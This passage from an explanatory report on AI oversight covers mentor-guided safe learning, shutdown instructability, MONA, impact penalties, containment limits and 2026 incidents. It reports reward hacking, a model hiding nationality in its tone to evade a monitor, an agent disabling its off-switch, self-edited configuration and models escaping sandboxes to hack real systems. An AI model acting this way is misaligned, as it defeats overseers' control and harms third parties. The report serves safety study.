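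Suppose the learner has stored two cases. In one, the mentor waited on a spot of 2 millimetres, and in the other, the mentor ordered a biopsy for a spot of 6 millimetres. The learner treats a new case as familiar if the spot's size is within 0.5 millimetres of a stored case.

| New spot | Proposed action | Nearest case with that action | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 mm | Wait | 2 mm (0.3 away) | Waits |
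| 5.8 mm | Wait | 2 mm (3.8 away) | Asks the mentor |
| 12 mm | Biopsy | 6 mm (6 away) | Asks the mentor |

The 5.8-millimetre spot is very close to a stored case, but the mentor ordered a biopsy in that case, so it does not support waiting. A general test of whether the input looked familiar would have missed this.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. Suppose L is 0.001 per millimetre and the learner departs from the mentor's choice 20 times. Each departure raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.001 × 0.5, so together they add at most one percentage point. For longer runs, the learner must use a smaller distance to keep the total falling, which means asking about more finely spaced cases.

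### Earning reward as well as staying safe

A learner could avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper therefore adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect which situations come next. It illustrates the difficulty with an example in which the learner must choose between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where reward is low forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the learner can't do better than guess which is which.

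Plaut and colleagues measure regret by starting the learner and the mentor in the same place, letting each act separately, and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven, a learner in Hell has almost the largest possible regret. Some other definitions of regret would count that learner as a success, because it does as well as anyone could from Hell.

They prove that the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe can also keep both the average regret in reward and the rate of asking for help close to zero on long runs. The learner never sees payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of those functions treat failing to reach the mentor's good situations as the catastrophe, so a learner that stayed safe by avoiding most situations would fail. The proof also requires local generalisation to hold for what happens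 next, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation must give similar probabilities for the next situation.

The result is striking because nobody resets the learner and it may never see the same situation twice. But convergence can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the main factor in the bound on how often the learner asks the mentor over T steps is T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, that factor is about 3% when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. Starting the learner with a set of the mentor's past decisions could help considerably. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has for complex inputs. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

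### When the mentor does not know either

These guarantees are harder to rely on during discovery because a learner can stop asking people questions only as its situations become familiar. The bound on the number of questions grows with the range of situations raised to the power n, so doubling the range when n is 3 multiplies that factor by eight. A system that keeps encountering unfamiliar situations may never ask less often, and people have limited time to answer.

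The guarantee also limits only how much worse the learner does than its mentor. Suppose the mentor is a chemist who has to choose between two ways of heating a compound that nobody has made before, and both would cause an explosion. A learner that copied the chemist's choice would cause an explosion and still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

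A mentor can be safe without understanding the discovery if some action is known to be harmless. For example, the chemist could refuse to heat the compound. But then the learner would learn to refuse too, and nobody would find out whether the compound was useful. The learner in these theorems observes no rewards, so it cannot find out that an action the mentor rejects is better. If its mentors had been Go professionals, it would probably have learned not to play Move 37.

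Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that can do better than its mentor. It asks the mentor for help when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does, and otherwise takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden rewards and permanent traps, where the mentor knew how to avoid the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7% of steps. It earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it could still walk into a trap while pursuing a reward because it had generalised wrongly from what it had seen.

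Letting the learner propose its own actions for the mentor to approve would also allow it to go beyond the mentor. But Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if they would never carry it out themselves because it is too complicated to find by chance. It is therefore safer to ask mentors what they would do than to ask them to approve a proposed action. This difference also matters when people approve a system's plans during training.

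A learner without a mentor may still have the option of not acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 and possibly a huge loss. It knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from it, so it can explore cautiously outwards from there. But suppose every situation it meets is 100 units from the familiar one, L is 1 and the run has 100 rounds. In one world, acting always earns 1, so a learner that never acts misses a total reward of 100. In another, acting even once loses 99. Abstaining reveals nothing about which world the learner is in. Liaw and Plaut prove that when every situation is this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low average regret, and the learner's best choice is always to abstain.

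### What other approaches have to assume

Constrained reinforcement learning needs no mentor, but it assumes that the learner already knows one safe way to behave. The learner maximises reward while keeping the expected safety cost of each attempt, or episode, below a limit τ. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which the learner starts with a policy whose expected cost c₀ is known to be below τ. It repeats this policy until it has enough data, then chooses others using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. With high probability, no policy it tries has an expected cost above τ. The gap τ − c₀ gives the learner room to explore, and halving that gap doubles the main term in the bound on its regret.

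If the learner knows only that a safe policy exists, Liu and colleagues' method can keep the total excess over the safety limit bounded but can't rule it out. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues handle cases where no policy stays strictly below the limit (*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, 2025). In those cases, the excess grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. Recent work still relies on a known safe policy to avoid any excess. For a self-driving car, Li, Shu and colleagues suggest that learning could start from a cautious rule-based controller (*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

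A learner can meet a guarantee about total cost and still have dangerous episodes. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that under one common measure, safer episodes can cancel out violations. If the limit is 1 per episode and the cost alternates between 0 and 2, that measure shows no overall violation, even though every other episode exceeds the limit.

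A learner with zero violation can still have accidents, because the limit applies to the expected cost. Costs can't be negative, so a policy can be strictly below the limit only if the limit is above zero. If the limit allows a 0.1% chance of a crash per episode, a learner that stays just within it for 1,000 episodes has only about a 37% chance of never crashing. The method also relies on resets between episodes and on costs that somebody has defined and can measure.

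Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can avoid dangers that nobody has defined. It holds many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

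The safety proof resembles the argument about the valve, with an imagined disaster in place of the imagined paradise. For any event E that has never happened, consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The evidence can't count against this model more than against the true one, because the two agree about everything so far. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the disaster model in view and won't cause E. Write w for the agent's initial probability for the true model and c for the disaster model's initial probability as a fraction of w. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

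1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Suppose w is 1% and c is 0.1%. With pessimism β at 95%, the formula guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act for a long time first could raise w and so lower the β required.

This approach assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and its calculations are generally impractical. It also suppresses harmless discoveries, because they are unprecedented too. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a coin between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better one. But the more pessimistic the agent is, the more often a person has to try something new first.

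### Making more mistakes recoverable

People can also change where the learner explores. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange things so that a child's mistake may break an arm but not a neck. A drug-discovery system can test thousands of molecules on cells in a dish, where a toxic one kills only those cells. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general system will still meet unfamiliar situations once people use it. For example, a molecule that is harmless in a dish may injure the first patient who takes it.

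## How can a system's influence on the world and on its overseers be limited?

Once people put a learner's discoveries to use, the learner affects the world outside the laboratory, including its overseers. For example, a chatbot that earns more reward for longer conversations may learn to talk users out of leaving. Overseers could forbid the kinds of manipulation they know about, but a learner that finds new strategies may find new kinds. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove a system's incentive to exert influence, or to penalise large effects of any kind.

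### Drawing the paths of influence

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent's decisions can affect and how those effects reach its reward. It has nodes for decisions, for facts about the world and for the quantities the agent maximises. An arrow means one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. Friedl and colleagues used these diagrams for their theorems about honest answers.

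Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a chatbot like the one above as their main example. A simplified diagram of it is:

conversation → user's instruction → chatbot's response → shutdown or not → reward

The conversation can change the user's instruction, which affects whether the chatbot keeps running and earning reward. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the test that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to its reward. If the chatbot's reward depended only on its first reply, no path would run through the instruction, so the incentive would disappear.

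*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that this analysis is only descriptive. Describing an incentive changes nothing unless it enters the agent's own decision problem. Somebody also has to draw the diagram's arrows, so the diagram will omit any way of influencing people that nobody has thought of.

### Keeping the power to stop a system

Carey and Everitt use their diagram to define what it takes for a person to stay in control. Write H = 0 if the person requests a shutdown, and S = 0 if the system shuts down along with any other agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to the person, where 0 is the lowest acceptable level. The first condition is obedience:

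P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here "do" means that somebody sets the instruction to "shut down", whatever the person would otherwise have said. The system must obey even in situations where the person would not normally ask. The second condition is vigilance. If o is what the person observes,

E[U | o] < E[U if S = 0 | o] implies H = 0

A vigilant person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they observe, continuing would be worse on average than stopping. They may also request one when there is no need. The third condition is caution:

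E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it had replaced every other way of running a hospital, even a vigilant overseer might have no good reason to turn it off.

A system is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and always keeps the person vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system benefits the person on average, in the sense that E[U] ≥ 0. A vigilant person asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system does so. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the system always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping is acceptable.

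They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a guarantee that running the system is at least as good as shutting it down, however the person's values and behaviour change, as long as the person remains vigilant. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from continuing and half lose 1, while stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that respects their requests is worth 0.5 on average. A manipulative chatbot could also be worth 0.5 by tricking every user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then doing the opposite of what they request. But if users came to care only about whether it obeyed them, it would be worth −1, which is worse than shutting it down.

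The definition still permits some manipulation. A system may influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to make continuing worthwhile. Carey and Everitt's example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The definition even permits a system to manipulate someone into being vigilant.

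More recent work looks at what shutdown requests, or their absence, can reveal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an overseer might veto a system less often: trust, where the overseer has accurately observed good conduct, and capture, where the system has degraded the overseer's information or options. In a causal diagram, trust affects the overseer's decision only through accurate observation of what the system did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a shutdown request also gives an agent information about what people want, so an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to evading the request. This offers no protection against an agent that cares little about those preferences.

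### Vigilance towards an unfamiliar danger

New structure threatens vigilance most directly. Suppose a system designs drugs, and one design in ten contains an unfamiliar structure that makes it harmful. A harmful design is worth −5 and any other design is worth 1. For an overseer who can't see the structure, the average value of a design is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so they can let every design through and still count as vigilant.

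More information helps only if the overseer can tell what it implies. Suppose the system displays the structure, but the overseer doesn't know what it means and approves the same designs as before. The overseer is no longer vigilant, because the average value of a design with that structure is −5. The definition of vigilance uses the true average given what the overseer observes, not the average the overseer believes. An overseer who recognised the danger would stop the harmful designs and raise the average value to 0.9.

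Overseers could stay vigilant by stopping the system whenever they saw anything unfamiliar, but they would then lose the good discoveries too. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions. It requires the person's true values as an input, and they acknowledge that a developer who could supply those would have little need for instructions. For practical use, they suggest approximations such as having AI advisers debate a plan, or using interpretability tools to detect lies. These would have to work on dangers nobody has seen before, and the theorem about people who change their minds requires vigilance with probability 1.

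### Objectives that ignore a path

Developers can also change what the system maximises so that it gains nothing by influencing a chosen part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world "delicate" if people struggle to say what they want it to be like and deliberate influence could easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. Developers can calculate the reward as if those beliefs had developed without the system's influence, so they do not have to decide which beliefs to reward.

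Let a be the action under consideration and Z the delicate part of the world. The system maximises

E[U if it does a, but Z develops as it would under a default action]

In a simple illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking a long route and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them seems to gain nothing and the agent takes the long route.

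The objective removes the benefit of pushing the person but does not penalize it. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short route.

A simulation of content recommendation showed the same limit. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and the researchers marked users' preferences as delicate. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. Nobody has a general way to prove stability, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

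Carey and Everitt discuss an approach to shutdown called causal indifference, in which the system prepares for both possible instructions but ignores its own influence on which one it receives. It therefore has a reason to preserve its ability to obey, but no reason to keep the person properly informed. Developers also have to choose in advance which paths of influence the system should ignore. If it discovered a way to influence people through something nobody had marked as delicate, its objective would still reward it for doing so.

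### Rewarding one step at a time

A system may need time to build influence, so another approach is to make it short-sighted. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can invest in influence over a person's choices. Each round, the person can do a difficult task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0. If the adviser's influence is ε, the person's guaranteed value falls to 1 − ε. If the adviser only repeats what the person would have chosen anyway, the person still earns 1 every round, so they lose some control without any visible harm. An adviser that values each round at 60% of the one before stops building influence at ε = 1/3. This stopping point rises to 8/9 at 90% and to about 0.99 at 99%.

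Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that combines a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the present reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA uses only

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The learner proposes an action, and the overseer judges how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task without seeing what happens. Training then makes the action more or less likely based on that score alone. The next step is scored the same way, but its reward is never used to train earlier ones. The learner can still carry out long plans, provided each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

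MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a learner trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The learner still has an incentive to control the current state and reward, including the overseer's approval, so it may learn to mislead the overseer about the current step.

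Two experiments tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, using tasks with two steps each. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both receive a reward of 0.9, and the code then receives 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train the model's test writing. That reward is 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favour trivial tests.

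The experiment was consistent with this explanation. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests and earn a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same reward for each step, so the improvement didn't come from better supervision.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost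 never found any. Under MONA, changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect the decisions.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced the hidden code. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. A system can therefore learn to hide its reasoning even without a penalty on what it writes.

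In the third test, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the original experiment and adds a test in which a trained classifier gave the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
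|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

In the last row, the agent didn't cheat, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the result to insufficient training. This test therefore doesn't show whether a learned overseer would stay safe once the agent became competent.

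### What the overseer's judgement rules out

MONA depends on the overseer judging a plan by how good it seems, not by its results. In one variation of the loan task, a fixed copy of a model finished the task, and the score for its decision served as the approval. The trained model learned to use its tone to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

This restriction also limits discovery. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a familiar Go move wins 50% of the time and a strange one wins 60%, but the overseer thinks the strange one wins only 20%. MONA trains the learner to play the familiar move. It cannot find plans that only the result would prove right, and Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way. MONA can still go beyond imitation, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could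 not have devised.

Developers can compromise by letting the learner optimise over a few future steps. In the grid world, a longer horizon improved performance but made cheating more likely. Developers also have to choose the size of a step, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too small to do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than its overseer.

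In 2025, MONA's developers considered it unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised improving cheating detection first. They recommended MONA for cases where people can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

### Penalising side effects

Impact penalties are broader, since developers don't have to list which side effects are bad. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. For example, the agent is penalised more for pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be moved out again, than for pushing it along an open floor.

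Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, an approach they call attainable utility preservation. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × (|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …) / scale

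A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The penalty can be scaled by dividing it by the total value of the other goals if the agent does nothing. Suppose there are two other goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking a vase would lower the second to 4. The penalty is λ × 6/20, or about 0.2 if λ is 0.67. An agent that could earn almost as much reward by walking round the vase would do so, even though nobody had told it that vases matter.

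The other goals can be random. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, probably because actions that damage one goal tend to affect many others. The details of the penalty matter a great deal, though, as simpler designs showed:

| Design | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Compare the world with how it started | Took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it |
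| Compare it with a world where the agent never acted | Rescued a vase for a reward, then put it back on the belt to break |
| Penalise only lost abilities | Disabled its off-switch |

The formula avoids the first two problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so the formula discourages disabling the off-switch by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. But the effect of disabling the switch may come several steps later. A version that learned without a model of the future failed the off-switch test, while a version that planned nine steps ahead passed it and four others.

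*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes harder problems with impact penalties. Measuring impact against doing nothing is a poor safety standard for a car on a motorway, where doing nothing is dangerous. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, so a penalty may stop the agent from acting at all. A penalty based only on the size of an effect also treats a cure and a poison alike if their effects are equally large. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment can also leave the agent with no incentive to undo what it has done. For example, an agent that opens a door is penalized because the wind will break a vase, but gets no credit for closing the door in time.

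An agent could also build another machine to act on its behalf. The first agent's abilities might then change very little, even if the new machine was very powerful. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* examines this loophole. *Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that even defining low impact remains difficult.

New discoveries add to these difficulties. A generally useful invention increases what an agent can do, so building it incurs a penalty even if it is harmless. A harmful effect may incur no penalty if the description of the world leaves it out. For example, a description without the ozone layer would have missed the damage refrigerants did to it.

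Some newer work penalises specific actions instead. *RLVP* (2026) recommends rewarding the system for completing the task and penalising bad actions that software can verify, such as running a destructive command. It warns against penalising a lack of progress at each step, because the system can most easily avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing. Penalising specific actions is more practical than measuring impact in general, but somebody has to know which actions are bad.

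### Adjusting the penalty after mistakes

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. Several overseers score each proposed action and a safe default. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, multiplied by λ. After each decision, λ changes according to

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

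The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

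A test of the method used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the solutions, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

| How the solution was chosen | Contained a planted flaw | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
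| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers' scores seem to have added little. Picking the most thorough solution at random one time in 11, and the least thorough otherwise, would also give a 5% rate of flaws and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The method did better in a text-based game. With a target of 15%, it reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and earned about as much reward as an unrestricted agent.

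The adjustment works only if somebody finds out whether each action was harmful. The researchers knew where they had planted the flaws, but an overseer may not recognise a new kind of harm for years. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate over many decisions. If a single failure would be unacceptable, people need limits in place before anything goes wrong, such as sandboxes and restricted permissions.

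## What can containment guarantee?

Containment uses technical means to limit what a system can reach or send out. It is attractive for overseeing discoveries because people can disconnect a system without understanding it. But a completely isolated system is useless, so people usually want a filter that blocks harmful actions and lets the rest through. No program can do this perfectly for every system.

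### The halting-problem argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that finishes for every program R and input D and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that people have already defined harm precisely.

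Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that ran the first on its own code and then did the opposite of whatever the first had predicted. The argument about harm runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
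2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. T can't hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T finishes.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T finishes.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

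For example, T might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm is then dangerous only if such a number exists, so a correct safety verdict would also settle Goldbach's 1742 conjecture. Watching T run for a while isn't enough, because a program that is still running may still stop later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five working states that halts after 47,176,870 steps.

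The theorem is about all programs, whereas an overseer usually has one system to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues try to apply it to a single machine by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and could carry out a harmful act. But a machine that can do both won't necessarily run T and then cause harm. The two abilities are also separate, since a laptop with no network connection can run almost any program but can't launch a missile.

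### What the theorem leaves open

This definition of containment requires the filter to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. People who mainly want safety can give up the second requirement. Suppose a checker has an hour to find a proof that a program is harmless. It allows the program if it finds one and blocks it otherwise. This checker may block some harmless programs, but it always finishes and, if its proofs are sound, never allows a harmful one.

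The checker must also block infinitely many harmless programs. If there were only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions and so build a perfect checker, which is impossible. A learner's discoveries may be blocked more often than its routine work, since an unfamiliar method is less likely to fit existing proof techniques.

A time limit removes the halting problem. If T may take at most a million steps, the checker can run it for a million steps and see whether it finishes. But a computer may still take far too long to answer a question that it can answer in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that one could check a network with a fixed input size by trying every input. For 100-bit inputs, or about 13 characters, a computer that tried a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

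The same problem weakens the objection that real computers have finite memory and so fall outside Turing's theorem. A memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer's states would take a much bigger computer, which would then need checking too.

People can also restrict a system's design. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for narrow classes of programs, such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligent machine couldn't be so narrow and still help with epidemics or climate change. This argument is about usefulness rather than computability, and it is only partly convincing. A system that could only output proofs for Lean to check couldn't manage an epidemic, but it could still settle famous problems in mathematics.

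### Building only from safe parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that people should build safety into a system's design instead of inspecting the finished system. Developers would first prove that a few components have some property, then combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, and every one would have the property.

Containment works well for guaranteeing that a system finishes. An ordinary network always finishes because it has a fixed number of layers, each doing a fixed amount of computation. An agent breaks this guarantee because it calls the network in a loop that might never end. Forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

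To guarantee acceptable outputs, Melo and colleagues add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects one, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies the judge, however strange the network's reasoning was. This method requires extra computation and makes some answers less useful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

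Combining parts also preserves harmlessness less reliably than it preserves finishing. Suppose a judge approves any email that mentions at most one customer. An agent allowed to send 10,000 emails could then disclose the names of 10,000 customers, one per email. Building from safe parts can guarantee a step limit or a maximum dose, but nobody has shown how to make it guarantee that a system harms no one.

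### Limiting the scope of action

Practical containment narrows a system's scope of action, meaning what it is able and permitted to do, without the need to predict everything it might do. Unlike an impact penalty, a technical limit doesn't depend on the system's objective.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer | The agent works in a sandbox, separate from other systems | The sandbox has an unknown flaw |
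| No network | The sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic | Somebody leaves a connection open |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can edit only one folder | The agent damages that folder |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | The agent discloses a secret |
| Approval | A person confirms every payment | The person misjudges the payment |

Permissions need particular care when an agent can change itself. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People did not notice the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An agent without permission to edit that file could not have done this.

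OpenAI tested user approval in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. A confirmation policy specified when the model should stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. With the policy, the share of tests with a harmful or unauthorised outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. For Astra, OpenAI recorded fewer unauthorised transactions with the policy but no fewer data leaks.

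The policy is an instruction, so it works only if the model identifies the steps that need approval and waits for it. A payment system that requires a code from the user's phone is a firmer limit, because the payment fails without the code. Either way, the person who approves the step has to understand its consequences.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in a sandbox. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's technical report describes these actions as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

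Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the attack on Hugging Face used a technique nobody had seen before, and that OpenAI's employees didn't know about it for several days. In this incident, therefore, new structure defeated containment. A learner that is good at finding new methods may find a gap that engineers don't know about and so can't close.

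Other failures that year happened without any such discovery. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

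In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

These were all hacking tests, in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder problems from a wider range of work. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much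 less severe than the hacking incidents. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now recommends that testers verify the sandbox before every evaluation and run a monitor that can stop a test in progress. It also recommends that they check that each task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way round it, and that they tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Anthropic suspects that its models, which had been told that everything was simulated, explained away signs that it was real.

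OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent. Suppose a sandbox, a network block and a monitor each fail in 1% of runs. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million, so the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 runs is about 0.1%. But if they also share a weakness that disables all three in one run in 1,000, that chance rises to about 63%.

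### Testing whether a model stays within its target

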